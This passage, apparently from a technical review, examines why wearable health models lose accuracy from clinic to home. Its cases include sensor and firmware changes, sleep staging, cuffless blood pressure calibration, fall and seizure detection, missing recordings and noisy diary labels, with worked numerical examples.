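| Lower sampling rate | 64 samples a second instead of 256 | Nothing above half the new rate |
| New body site | Pulse at the wrist instead of the finger | Only what the two sites share |
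| Lost channel | No band around the chest to record breathing | Only what the remaining channels also carry |
| Signal derived by another route | Breathing estimated from chest movement | Often the rhythm, but not the exact waveform |

The effect of sampling rate depends on what the model uses. A sensor that takes 64 samples a second can represent only frequencies below 32 Hz. In *Wearable Sleep-Stage Classification*, Tallal, Agrawal and Kshirsagar (2026) analysed pulse signals from a wristband at 64 Hz and a finger clip at 256 Hz. They filtered both to between 0.1 and 8 Hz and resampled both to 32 Hz, which removed the difference in rate before the signals reached a model. Sampling rate matters more for the timing of single heartbeats. Samples are 16 milliseconds apart on the wristband and 4 on the finger clip, so a model that relies on small changes in the time between beats may miss some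 of them on the wristband, although interpolation can recover part of the timing.

Moving an electrode can lose information that no filter restores. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, and each of its channels is the difference in voltage between two electrodes. A commercial headband called ZMax normally compares the side of the forehead with the middle. A slow wave that raises both voltages by a similar amount nearly cancels out. Sleep laboratories usually compare an electrode on the scalp with one on the mastoid, the bone behind the ear. The two arrangements are related by

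(side − mastoid) = (side − middle) + (middle − mastoid)

The standard headband doesn't record the last term, so software can't reconstruct the laboratory channel. In *The Potential of Ensemble‐Based Automated Sleep Staging on Single‐Channel EEG Signal*, Salfi, Corigliano and colleagues (2026) instead changed the wiring and attached the reference electrode to the mastoid.

Optical pulse sensors can miss whole heartbeats. If a beat ejects too little blood, an ECG still records its electrical activity, but no detectable pulse reaches the wrist, so a watch underestimates the heart rate. A model can learn that a watch tends to read low in certain patients, but it can't locate the missing beats from the pulse alone.

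### When only the software changes

Most wearables process their signals before anyone else receives them, so a model's inputs can change while the hardware stays the same. Processing that is sensible for one purpose may be harmful for another. Tallal and colleagues, for example, kept only heartbeat intervals between 0.30 and 2.00 seconds. This removes many false beats from a sleep recording, but it would also remove every pause longer than two seconds, which a model for detecting dangerous pauses would need.

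Manufacturers can also alter a watch after selling it. Mehta (2026), in *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes*, reports that Google added blood pressure trends, insulin resistance trends and a measure of breathing during sleep to the Pixel Watch 3 and 4 in September 2026. That update added new outputs, but one that changed an existing filter, or the rule for rejecting a doubtful heartbeat, would affect a prediction model in the same way as a new sensor. Owners install updates at different times, so the model would receive a mix of old and new versions of the input for a while.

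A developer who stores raw waveforms can run both versions of the software on the same recordings and measure the difference. If the developer has stored only the watch's heart rates or sleep stages, that comparison is impossible, and a software change may look like a change in the patients. Proprietary scoring also makes devices hard to compare, as Salfi and colleagues point out about headband makers' own sleep-staging programs.

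### A sleep model on a home chest patch

The standard way to measure sleep is polysomnography, an overnight recording of brain activity, eye movements, muscle tone, heartbeat and breathing. An expert divides the night into 30-second epochs and assigns each to a stage. Studies with four stages use wake, light sleep (N1 and N2 combined), deep sleep (N3) and REM sleep. The heart and lungs behave differently in each stage, so a model can estimate the stages without brain recordings.

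One such model, wav2sleep, was trained on more than 10,000 polysomnography recordings. It reached a kappa of 0.78 on held-out recordings of the same type, using a clinical ECG and a breathing band around the chest. In *Longitudinal cardiorespiratory wearable sleep staging in the home*, Davidson, Carter and colleagues (2026) tested the model on patients in Oxfordshire who had insomnia and symptoms of depression and were undergoing sleep restriction therapy, which limits time in bed. Of 17 recruits, 13 had good recordings from at least three-quarters of their study nights, which gave 105 nights in total.

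Each patient wore two devices. An adhesive chest patch recorded the ECG and movement signals that the model used as inputs. A small EEG device, which patients attached themselves, recorded brain activity from one forehead electrode, along with eye movements and muscle tone. One blinded expert scored sleep stages from the EEG device's recordings as the reference standard.

The patch records no breathing waveform, so Davidson and colleagues derived one from its accelerometer. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most, to pick out the movement of the chest during breathing. An earlier version of the method assumed this movement was perpendicular to gravity, so it emphasised different parts of the chest depending on whether the sleeper lay on their back or side. Davidson and colleagues dropped that assumption to get closer to the signal from a chest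 band, which expands in any position.

They then tested the model unchanged, and again after fine-tuning, which means training it further on labelled data from the target. For each patient, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on ten other patients, used two more to decide when to stop, and tested it on that patient. The table gives kappa and each stage's recall (sensitivity).

| | Clinical recordings | Home patch, unchanged model | Home patch, fine-tuned model |
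|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.554 | 0.679 |
| Wake | 91% | 82–85% | about 81% |
| Light sleep | 89% | 87% | 74% |
| Deep sleep | 72% | 40% | 75% |
| REM sleep | 90% | 77–78% | 83% |

The 81% figure for wake follows from the fine-tuned model's overall accuracy and the number of epochs in each stage. The ranges in the third column cover versions of the model with and without the breathing signal.

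Deep sleep accounts for most of the loss, roughly 11 of 15 percentage points. Accuracy at home was 68%, but it would have been about 83% on the same mix of stages if the model had kept its clinical recall for every stage. The change to a derived breathing signal can't be the main reason, since a version that used only the ECG missed deep sleep about as often. That version had a kappa of 0.542 before fine-tuning and 0.655 afterwards, in both cases slightly lower than the model that also used the breathing signal.

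Davidson and colleagues argue that the forehead electrode changed the reference standard. Under the usual scoring rules, deep sleep depends on slow brain waves that exceed 75 microvolts. The experts who labelled the training recordings looked for these waves at electrodes near the middle of the scalp. Slow waves are larger towards the front of the head, so the same sleep can exceed the threshold at the forehead but not at the centre. The expert in the home study would then mark more deep sleep, and the model would be counted as wrong even where it was correct by the original standard.

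The stage counts support this. Deep sleep made up 40% of the patients' sleep in the home scores. In the headband study, two experts scored standard electrode recordings of healthy people with an average age of 26 and put deep sleep at 26%. One would expect insomnia patients with an average age of 38 to have less. The therapy may explain some of the excess, because people who are short of sleep tend to sleep more deeply.

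A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a scorer using standard electrodes would also have classed 26% of the Oxfordshire patients' sleep as deep, and the model still found 72% of that deep sleep. It would detect 19 of every 100 epochs of sleep as deep, while the forehead scorer counted 40. Its measured recall would then be about 47% even with no loss of signal quality, compared with the observed 40%. This estimate leaves out any epochs that the model and the forehead scorer both called deep but a laboratory scorer would have called light, and including them would raise it.

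Fine-tuning seems to have adapted the model to the new convention as well as the new signals. If it had adapted the model only to the signals, recall of light sleep should have stayed near 89%, but it fell from 87% to 74%, while recall of deep sleep rose slightly above its clinical level. A model fine-tuned this way would report more deep sleep than a laboratory would, which could mislead a clinician who compared its output with published norms.

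The size of each effect is unknown because nobody recorded central electrodes on the same nights. Headband data also complicate the argument a little, because they show that slow waves don't keep growing all the way to the front of the head. Salfi and colleagues found that slow waves measured 200 microvolts from peak to trough at the side of the forehead, compared with 205 at a standard frontal electrode further back. The explanation remains plausible, though, because the training labels for wav2sleep came from central electrodes, which are further back still.

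The labels explain only part of the drop in performance. Recall also fell for REM sleep, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that eye movements contaminated the forehead EEG and that the patch recorded poorer signals. Fine-tuning also reduced the standard deviation of accuracy between patients from 11.3 to 5.9 percentage points. In their example patient, the model tracked total sleep time equally well before and after fine-tuning, but it needed fine-tuning to track the proportions of the different stages. A clinic that wanted to know only how long patients slept might not need labelled home data.

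### Sleep staging at the wrist and forehead

A watch is easier to wear than a chest patch, but it captures less information about breathing. Three recent results for wrist sensors come from DREAMT, a public dataset of 100 adults who wore a research wristband during overnight polysomnography. Davidson and colleagues cite DREAMT as evidence that moving sleep models into the home is hard. According to Tallal and colleagues, however, the DREAMT recordings come from overnight clinical assessments. The finger-clip recordings they analysed, from the MESA study, come from people's homes. DREAMT is therefore better evidence about the change from finger to wrist than about the change from clinic to home.

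The published figures cover different numbers of sleep stages. SleepPPG-Net and WatchSleepNet are earlier models that estimate these stages from the pulse. Davidson and colleagues cite the results given here for both models.

| Model and signal | Trained or fine-tuned on this type of device | Stages | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SleepPPG-Net, clinical finger clip | Yes | 4 | 0.74 |
| SleepPPG-Net, DREAMT wristband | Yes | 3 | 0.426 |
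| WatchSleepNet, DREAMT wristband | Yes | 3 | 0.553 |
| Tallal and colleagues, DREAMT wristband | Yes | 3 | 0.479 |
| wav2sleep, home chest patch | No | 4 | 0.554 |
| wav2sleep, home chest patch | Yes | 4 | 0.679 |
| Salfi and colleagues, home headband | No | 5 | 0.841 |

WatchSleepNet on the wrist and the unchanged wav2sleep on the chest both scored 0.55, but the scores are not directly comparable because WatchSleepNet's covers only three stages (wake, REM and all other sleep). WatchSleepNet would probably score below 0.55 on four stages, because separating light from deep sleep is one of the harder parts of the task. In tests by Tallal and colleagues, the average F1 across stages fell from 0.65 with three stages to 0.51 with four and 0.45 with five.

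The fall from 0.74 to 0.426 for SleepPPG-Net is also larger than it looks, since the second task had fewer stages. Fine-tuning didn't prevent it, which suggests the wrist signal lacked some of the information in the finger signal. But DREAMT is small, and its participants were being assessed for sleep problems. When Tallal and colleagues trained on about 2,000 people from MESA instead of 100, results for the finger signal improved, so a shortage of training data may account for part of the difference.

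The headband did far better because it records brain activity, which defines the stages. Salfi and colleagues recorded ten healthy people at home with their rewired headband and standard polysomnography at the same time. Equipment failures left 35 of 42 nights usable. They ran four existing programs, none trained on headband data, on the headband's single channel and averaged the probabilities the programs gave each stage. Kappa was 0.841 with five stages and 0.866 with four.

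By comparison, a program written for the headband's usual electrode arrangement had a kappa of 0.72 in an earlier study of 135 nights. The difference suggests that restoring the original signal can work better than fitting a new model to an altered one, but the two studies had different participants. Salfi and colleagues didn't record the usual arrangement on the same nights, so they couldn't measure how much the new wiring contributed. Researchers also visited each evening to attach the electrodes, and patients who do this alone may get poorer recordings.

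### Blood pressure without a cuff

A cuff measures blood pressure by squeezing the arm until the artery closes and then releasing it. A watch can't do this, so wearable sensors record related signals and an algorithm estimates the pressure from them, as *The role of artificial intelligence in hypertension management* explains. One common signal is pulse transit time, the delay between the heart's electrical signal and the arrival of the pulse at the wrist. Higher pressure stiffens the arteries and makes the pulse travel faster. Muscle tension in the artery walls also changes the delay. Posture matters too, because raising the wrist by 10 cm lowers the pressure in its arteries by about 8 mmHg without changing the pressure at the heart.

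Many devices therefore need calibration. The user takes a cuff reading at rest, and the device adjusts that reading by an estimated change. This can make a device look accurate even if its sensor contributes nothing. Suppose average systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, and each person's resting pressure varies around their own average with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg. A device that just repeats its calibration reading would have a correlation of 0.90 with later resting readings, and its errors would have a standard deviation of 7.1 mmHg. The international standard ISO 81060-2 allows a standard deviation of up to 8 mmHg on its main test, provided the average error is at most 5 mmHg.

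If each person's pressure varies by 15 mmHg over an ordinary day, the same device's errors grow to 15.8 mmHg, and it misses every rise and fall. It was accurate at rest because it was calibrated to each person. A calibration at rest also covers only a small part of the day, because blood pressure rises sharply on waking and falls during sleep, as *Towards trustworthy AI-driven cuffless blood pressure monitoring* notes.

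A model that does use its sensor can still give estimates close to the calibration value. Let r be the correlation between the sensor's signal and changes in one person's blood pressure. When r is low, a model that minimises its average error shrinks its estimates towards the calibration value. If the relationship is linear, a true change of Δ moves the estimate by only r²Δ on average, so with r = 0.3, a rise of 30 mmHg moves the estimate by 2.7 mmHg. Shrinkage minimises error in people at rest, but it hides the large changes that home monitoring is supposed to find.

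*Smartwatch-Based Blood Pressure Measurement Demonstrates Insufficient Accuracy* (Falter, Scherrenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared a calibrated Samsung watch with a cuff that took readings over at least 24 hours in 40 cardiology patients. According to the review *Smartwatches in healthcare medicine*, the watch read too high at pressures up to 140 mmHg and too low above that, and its readings varied less than the cuff's. Shrinkage would produce this pattern. The watch still identified high daytime pressure with 85% sensitivity and 89% specificity, possibly because the calibration reading had already shown which patients had it.

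There was also little evidence on how calibrated watches perform in people with hypertension (persistently high blood pressure). *Smartphone / smartwatch-based cuffless blood pressure measurement*, a position paper from the Korean Society of Hypertension, acknowledged that some watches had met the international standard, but noted that only 30% of the people in the validation study had hypertension and that errors grew as pressure rose. *Wearable, cuffless, and portable devices for blood pressure monitoring (2015–2025)*, a review by Bustamante-Rodríguez, Ballena-Caicedo and colleagues (2026), still lists calibration and sensitivity to changing conditions among the obstacles to evaluation.

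The earlier Aurora project tested cuffless blood pressure measurement in the laboratory and in daily life, and released a public dataset. *Hypertension screening via awake–sleep differences in photoplethysmogram signals* (2026) uses data from 180 of its participants, 42 of them with hypertension, and compares each person's optical pulse signal when awake and asleep. The idea is that the signal changes less between the two states in people with untreated hypertension. Subtracting one state's signal from the other's cancels any constant offset from the device or the skin, so no cuff reading is necessary. It doesn't cancel errors that differ between day and night, such as those from movement.

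Newer watch features also avoid calibration. They combine many readings to estimate whether the wearer has hypertension, and no longer try to report a blood pressure. Apple's version received US clearance in 2025. In a 30-day study with home cuff readings as the reference standard, it alerted 41.2% of people with undiagnosed hypertension and 7.7% of people without it, according to epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* (2026). If someone's prior chance of hypertension is 30%, an alert raises it to about 70%, but no alert lowers it only to about 22%. DeGeurin (2026), in *Smartwatch blood pressure monitoring was okay. AI is making it better*, describes the concern that people who receive no alert may feel safe and skip a proper test.

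In November 2026, Ming-Zher Poh and colleagues at Google published a similar system in *Nature*. It uses the optical pulse signal, wrist movement and the wearer's height. 赵 (2026), in the Chinese news report *智能手表也能检测高血压了*, says that the researchers trained it on nearly 500,000 hours of watch data from 2,109 people. They then compared the watch with an ordinary cuff reading in a clinic in 196 other people, using a cuff worn for 24 hours as the reference standard for both. Sensitivity was 65.8% for the watch and 55.3% for the clinic reading, and specificity was 90% for both.

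Yesil (2026), in *Smartwatch AI Outperforms In-Clinic Hypertension Screening*, interprets this as the watch outperforming the clinic reading and adds that 80.6% of the people the watch flagged had hypertension. Together, the percentages imply that 76 of the 196 participants had hypertension. The watch found 50 of them and the clinic reading found 42, and each method gave 12 false alarms. The difference of eight people is not statistically significant, so the result supports calling the two methods comparable. The watch's sensitivity is well above that of Apple's feature, but the two studies used different participants and reference standards.

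Averaging over several days reduces random noise, as in the four-reading example, and because the system uses no calibration reading, it can't score well by repeating one. But detecting hypertension is easier than tracking pressure. A watch could do it by picking up lasting differences between people, such as stiffer arteries, without following anyone's pressure from hour to hour. The test excluded people who took blood pressure medication, so it can't show whether the watch's estimate would fall when treatment lowers their pressure.

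## Free-living conditions: movement, missing recordings and uncertain labels

A model can perform worse on data recorded at home than on data recorded in a clinic, even when the same person wears the same device. At home, people move in ways that no test protocol covered, and they sometimes wear the device badly or leave it off. Nobody is there to record what happened, so it is harder to tell when the model is wrong. Much of the evidence comes from detectors of falls, physical activity and seizures, which researchers have tested both under supervision and in ordinary life.

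### Staged falls and real ones

A typical wearable fall detector uses a three-axis accelerometer and combines its readings into an overall magnitude, √(x² + y² + z²), which stays at about 1 g (the acceleration due to gravity) while the wearer is still. During a fall, the magnitude dips as the body drops and peaks on impact, and the sensor's angle then shows that the wearer is lying down. The detector raises an alarm if these signs pass preset thresholds. Developers have usually set the thresholds using healthy volunteers who fall onto mats, because real falls are hard to capture. Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, estimated that recording 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days.

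Thirteen published fall detectors had an average sensitivity of 57% on 29 real falls, mostly by people with progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease that impairs balance. The detector with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity had scored 100% on both with staged falls, and had given 0.6 false alarms a day. On the real data, its sensitivity fell to 83% and it gave about 5 false alarms a day. The number of false alarms in a day's recording from three of the patients ranged from 3 to 85 across the 13 detectors.

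Volunteers who simulate falls know they are about to fall, and they end up lying on a mat. Some of the patients hit a wall or landed on a bed, which softened the impact, and others landed on their knees or buttocks and never lay down. Detectors that required more signs of a fall therefore tended to miss more real falls. If each of four signs appeared in 90% of real falls, independently of the others, only 66% of real falls would show all four.

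Bagalà and colleagues lowered one fall detector's impact threshold from 3.52 g to 1.79 g so that it caught every real fall. Its specificity was then only 19%, because many ordinary movements also exceeded 1.79 g.

A fall detector with high specificity can still raise frequent false alarms, because people make so many movements in a day. In *The Impact of the Accelerometer Sampling Rate* (2025), one person wore a detector for seven ordinary days without falling. The device analysed 1,147 sudden movements and wrongly classed 58 as falls, which gives a specificity of 95% and about eight false alarms a day.

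More realistic training data seem to help. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a detector developed using staged versions of the most common falls among older people. It detected 8 of 10 real falls and gave 1.2 to 3.6 false alarms a day, but with only ten falls the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. By 2020, Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues had 143 real falls, enough to both train and test detectors (*Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*). *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* (2025) reviews a later system for these patients, trained and tested on data from their homes. It had 92% sensitivity and gave 0.65 false alarms a day, but the dataset contained only 270 seconds of falling.

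*The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a review from November 2026, found that most wearable detectors had still been tested only on falls staged by healthy volunteers, with accuracies of 95 to 100%. In *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices*, Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) report that models trained offline still lose accuracy on live data from phones and watches, and that soft falls are especially hard to detect.

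The largest recent test on spontaneous falls covered here used a ceiling camera instead of a wearable. In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) monitored seven residents of a Japanese care facility for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders. Two researchers watched all the footage and found 74 falls within the camera's view, of which the system had detected 39 (53%). After the developers fixed faults that appeared with the first four residents, the system detected 23 of 34 falls (68%) among the other three. Both rates are well below those for staged falls, but staff had reported only 28% of the 74 falls.

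### Everyday activity and home exercises

Models that classify physical activity also lose accuracy outside the laboratory, though usually less than fall detectors. In *Machine and Deep Learning for Detection of Moderate-to-Vigorous Physical Activity*, Zi, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 studies of models that detect activity above a set intensity, typically three times resting energy use. Random forests, the most common method, averaged 90.1% accuracy in laboratories and 83.5% in free-living conditions. Simple neural networks averaged 91.6% and 79.4%. Zi and colleagues reported declines ranging from 3.1% to 16.2%. Only 19 of the 45 analyses in these studies (42.2%) included a free-living test.

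These declines can't be attributed to free-living conditions alone, because the laboratory and free-living figures come mostly from different studies. The reference standards also differ. Most laboratory analyses measured energy use from oxygen consumption, whereas most free-living ones relied on observers who labelled activities from video or photographs. Some of the highest accuracies also came from studies that left out transitions, such as standing up from a chair, which people can't avoid at home.

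Accuracy can stay high even when a model's performance declines, because people are inactive for most of the day. If only 5% of the day is vigorous enough to count as activity, a model that never detects activity is 95% accurate. Across all the analyses in the review, accuracy averaged only 1.4 percentage points lower in free-living conditions than in the laboratory, while F1 averaged 8.5 points lower. But F1 also falls when activity becomes rarer, so the F1 difference probably overstates the decline in performance.

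*The Importance of Real-World Validation of Machine Learning Systems* (Argent, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2021) took a system trained on recordings from a clinic and tested it in people's homes. The system uses a sensor worn on the shin to judge whether people do leg exercises correctly. Its software divides the recording into repetitions and then classifies each one. For each exercise, the training data contained about 700 repetitions by 35 to 38 rehabilitation patients. The home test included 10 healthy older people and 11 patients who had recently had a knee replacement. Two physiotherapists labelled every repetition from video.

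The table gives the share of correct repetitions that the system accepted as correct. Specificity isn't available for the healthy group because they made no mistakes.

| Exercise | Held-out patients in the clinic | Healthy people at home | Knee patients at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heel slide | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Straightening the knee over a rolled towel | 94% | 86% | 53% |
| Straight leg raise | 96% | 76% | 45% |
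| Seated knee extension | 97% | 100% | 60% |

For healthy people, being at home made no difference to the system's performance on two exercises and lowered it by about 8 and 20 percentage points on the others. Some people exercised on a soft bed, others on a sofa or the floor, and the rolled towel varied in size. The system did much worse with the knee patients on three exercises, rejecting 40 to 55% of the repetitions they had done correctly. Dividing the recordings into repetitions by hand barely changed this, so the errors came mainly from the classification.

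The patients' results probably reflect cohort shift more than the change of setting, because nobody in the training data was recovering from a knee replacement. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 19 to 100% for the patients' seated extension. A physiotherapist supervised the patients' sessions, so the test doesn't cover patients fitting the sensor and exercising alone.

### Seizures at home

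Tonic-clonic seizures, in which the body stiffens and then jerks, are easier to detect because the movement is distinctive. *Automated seizure detection using wearable devices* (Mohamed, Shaikh and Piaggio, 2026) pooled 31 studies that used video and EEG as the reference standard. Sensitivity for tonic-clonic seizures was 89.9%, with 1.43 false alarms per 24 hours. For focal seizures, which start in one part of the brain and may involve little movement, sensitivity was 73.5%, with 2.85 false alarms per 24 hours.

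Patients under video monitoring spend much of their time in bed or in a chair. At home they also make rhythmic arm movements, such as brushing their teeth or beating eggs, that can resemble the jerking of a seizure. One Apple Watch detector, which *Movement Disorders and Smart Wrist Devices* (2025) reviews, gave 0.05 false alarms a day in hospital and 0.1 a day, or one every ten days, among outpatients. If someone has one tonic-clonic seizure a month and wears a detector with 90% sensitivity and that outpatient rate, about 23% of the alerts would be correct. At the pooled rate of 1.43 false alarms a day, about 2% would be.

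The range of activity that developers sample also matters for detectors that use heart signals. *Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* (2025) tested a device that sets each patient's threshold from their first 24 hours, which include assigned tasks such as riding an exercise bike. Four recordings produced 65 of the 90 false alarms. Two of those four patients had skipped the bike, so their thresholds may have been too low to allow for ordinary exertion.

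### Devices worn badly or not at all

*The research progress of wearable digital health technologies in epilepsy management* (2026) reports that most of the devices in one comparison detected over 90% of generalised convulsive seizures "when correctly placed". At home, correct placement depends on the patient. In a fall detector, placement affects the test for lying down more than the impact threshold. The threshold uses the overall magnitude, which doesn't depend on the sensor's angle, so it remains valid if the belt slips round. For the lying test, several of the detectors in the 2012 comparison counted a reading of 0.5 g or less on the vertical axis as lying. An upright sensor reads 1 g, and the reading falls with the cosine of its tilt, reaching 0.5 g at 60 degrees. If the sensor has already slipped 30 degrees forward, a wearer who bends forward another 30 degrees will seem to be lying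 down.

A device records almost no movement whether it is on a bedside table or on a sleeping person. If software classifies non-wear as rest, a 45-minute swim with the device off is recorded as 45 minutes of rest. The traditional remedy is to treat any long run of zero movement, often at least 60 minutes, as non-wear.

Skovgaard, Roswall and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizability and performance of methods to detect non-wear with free-living accelerometer recordings*, compared this rule with more complex methods on data from 106 children and adolescents. For gaps longer than an hour, the simple rule was one of the two best methods, with an F1 above 0.96. It can't detect shorter gaps, which made up 28% of all gaps but only 1.3% of non-wear time. Missing them has little effect on a weekly activity total, but could matter for a model that makes a prediction every few minutes.

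Two of the trained models performed poorly under distribution shift. A random forest trained on adults' wrist data had an F1 of 0.94 on the adolescents' wrist data, but its accuracy on hip and thigh data was only 56%. A neural network that detects the movements of taking a device off and putting it back on was trained on adults aged 40 to 84. It found only 1 to 2% of the short non-wear time among the young participants, perhaps because they handle devices differently.

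A small decision tree that included skin temperature did best on short gaps, with an F1 of 0.72 to 0.79. The comparison may favour the tree because the researchers labelled the true gaps by inspecting movement and temperature, the same signals the tree used. The simple rule may also do less well in older people, who sit still for longer.

### When a gap is informative

Software that detects every gap in the data must still account for why the gap occurred. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* describes one form of this problem, clinical presence shift, which is a change in what staff record and when. In the intensive care unit it analyses, patients who arrived at a weekend and went on to do well had fewer kinds of laboratory test than similar weekday patients. Having few kinds of test therefore means something different for a weekend patient than for a weekday one.

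At home, the patient decides when to record. Suppose a patient's heart condition is bad on 10% of days. In a supervised study, staff follow up on missing recordings and obtain one on 95% of both good and bad days. At home, the patient makes a recording on 80% of good days but only 40% of bad days, when recording is often too much effort.

| | Supervised study | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a bad day when there is a recording | 10% | 0.04 / 0.76 = 5% |
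| Risk of a bad day when there is none | 10% | 0.06 / 0.24 = 25% |
| Risk for a reading that meant 50% in the study | 50% | 33% |

The last row follows because a bad day is half as likely as a good one to produce a recording, which halves the odds of a bad day whatever the reading. A model from the study would therefore overestimate risk on days with a recording and underestimate it on days without one, even though neither the patient nor the sensor has changed.

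Gaps in recording can also occur because a patient's health has improved. Viana, Duun‐Henriksen and colleagues (2025), in *Real‐world epilepsy monitoring with ultra‐long‐term subcutaneous electroencephalography*, followed 10 people with epilepsy who had an EEG electrode under the scalp, connected to a recorder outside the body. One participant, who had received a nerve stimulator at the same time, unexpectedly stopped having seizures with impaired awareness. He lost the motivation to record and averaged 4.1 hours a day, compared with a median of 18.8 for the group. A model trained to use gaps as a sign of worsening health would have made the wrong prediction for him.

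The amount of missing data is hard to predict from one study to the next, even when both use an electrode under the scalp. The median participant in the study by Viana and colleagues recorded for 78% of the time, while participants in the study by Van Norden, Kho and colleagues (2025), *Ultra-long-term subcutaneous EEG recordings in ten epilepsy patients*, recorded for 27%.

### Labels from diaries, surveys and alarms

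In a controlled setting, staff can watch a video or score a full set of signals to decide what happened. At home, researchers often rely on diaries, or on surveys that people fill in hours later. Even incident reports written by professionals agreed with video on the cause of the imbalance only 45.5% of the time in one long-term care study covered by the November 2026 review of fall technology.

Viana and colleagues checked seizure diaries against almost 72,000 hours of EEG. Participants had failed to report 388 of 754 seizures (52%), and 140 of their 506 diary entries during recording (28%) matched no seizure on the EEG. Agreement ranged from almost none in one participant to nearly perfect in another. One person left many nighttime seizures out of the diary, so it suggested a strong daily rhythm that the EEG did not show. Some of the unmatched entries may have been real seizures, because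 the electrode covers only one side of the head. Most of these entries also described seizures without loss of awareness, which are hard to see even on a full EEG.

A larger study, *Monitoring Antiseizure Medication Change Using Ultra Long‐Term Electroencephalogram* (2026), covered more than 9,000 seizures at nine centres and also found about twice as many on the EEG as in diaries. The ratio varied between people and over time, so researchers can't simply double a diary count. The reporting method also matters. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Wearable Devices in Pediatric Clinical Care* (2025) describes a project in Cape Town in which caregivers reported 79% of seizure events through a digital system and 5% in paper diaries.

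Such errors lower a model's measured accuracy even if its predictions are as good as before. For example, if 100 of 1,000 periods contain a seizure, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90 periods with a seizure and 90 without. A diary with error rates close to those Viana and colleagues found might record only 50 of the seizures and add 20 that never happened. If the diary's errors are unrelated to the detector's, the detector flags 45 of the 50 real entries and 2 of the 20 false ones.

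| | Scored against what happened | Scored against the diary |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90 / 100 = 90% | 47 / 70 = 67% |
| Specificity | 810 / 900 = 90% | 797 / 930 = 86% |
| Positive predictive value | 90 / 180 = 50% | 47 / 180 = 26% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The false entries cause the whole drop in sensitivity, because the detector correctly gives no alert for most of them and these are counted as missed seizures. When a real seizure goes unreported, a correct alert is counted as a false alarm, which lowers positive predictive value.

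The care-facility study shows how much this could matter with real data. A positive predictive value of 45% implies that the camera system raised 86 alarms, 39 of them correct. Without the video, researchers would have had only the 21 falls that staff reported. Even if the system had caught all 21, its positive predictive value would have appeared to be 24%. Its measured sensitivity could have been anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on whether staff reported the falls it caught or the ones it missed.

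Label errors can also make a model look better than it is if the model and the labels miss the same events. Suppose half of all seizures are violent and half are subtle, and the detector catches 98% of the violent ones and 82% of the subtle ones. Its true sensitivity is 90%, but it would appear to be 98% if measured against a diary that contains only the violent seizures.

In the extreme case, a detector supplies its own reference standard. If experts review only the periods it flags, they will never find a seizure it missed, and its measured sensitivity will be 100% even if it missed many. Viana and colleagues used a detector to save reviewing time, but they also checked the hours around each diary entry and a random 10% of every recording. If these checks put the detector's sensitivity below 80% for a participant, they reviewed the whole recording. The detector's median sensitivity was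 70.5%.

Activity research has a similar problem. Two of the 45 analyses that Zi and colleagues reviewed took their labels from older intensity thresholds applied to a hip sensor. One widely used set of such thresholds misclassifies the intensity of about half of adults' activity, and a model trained on such labels will score well by reproducing their errors.

A simple formula helps to judge whether label errors could explain a particular result. Let q be the share of recorded events that really happened, and r the share of supposedly event-free periods that in fact contained an event. If the label errors are unrelated to the model's scores, then:

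measured AUROC = 0.5 + (q − r) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

In the diary example, q is 50/70 and r is 50/930, which gives the 0.76 in the table. The formula also applies to the stress model whose AUROC fell from 0.876 in the laboratory to 0.541 against nurses' end-of-shift surveys. If its true AUROC among the nurses were still 0.876, q − r would have to be 0.11. Periods that the nurses labelled stressful would then be only 11 percentage points more likely to be stressful than other periods, and the surveys would be almost worthless as labels. Even an observed AUROC of 0.656, the top of the 95% interval, would imply a difference of only 41 points. Random label errors alone are therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, and the changed link between movement and stress on the ward probably contributed.

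## Measuring how much accuracy is lost and why

Patients, sensors, settings and labels usually change together when a model moves from clinic to home, and a study's ability to separate their effects depends mainly on its design. The accuracy figures also need checking, because a flawed test can inflate the clinic figure and so exaggerate the loss.

### What each study design can attribute

Suppose a developer trains a model on supervised recordings of clinic patients who wear a hospital sensor. The developer then tests the same model, unchanged, on every combination of cohort, sensor and setting, and finds these error rates:

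| | Hospital sensor, supervised | Wearable, supervised | Hospital sensor, free-living | Wearable, free-living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic patients | 10% | 12% | 14% | 22% |
| Home users | 13% | 15% | 17% | 25% |

In this crossed design, the full move from clinic to home raises the error by 15 percentage points, from 10% to 25%. Changing the cohort alone adds 3 points to the clinic error, changing to the wearable alone adds 2, and changing to free-living conditions alone adds 4, for a total of 9. The remaining 6 points appear only when people use the wearable in free-living conditions. This could happen if a loose strap mattered little at rest but a lot during movement. Because those 6 points depend on both the sensor and the setting, fixing either one might recover them.

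Most studies fill only two of the eight cells:

| Design | Error rates compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated datasets | 10% and 25% | Everything that changed, in unknown proportions |
| Same people and wearable in both settings | 12% and 22% | The setting, for that cohort and sensor |
| Two devices worn at once in the clinic | 10% and 12% | The sensor, for that cohort under supervision |

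Recording the same people in both settings removes the differences between people, but the disease may still behave differently in each setting. Some people with Parkinson's disease have freezing of gait, in which they suddenly can't step forward although they mean to walk. Salomon, Gazit and colleagues (2024), in *A machine learning contest enhances automated freezing of gait detection*, note that freezing often disappears when patients walk in front of clinicians. The reference standard can also change, as it did in the Oxford sleep study.

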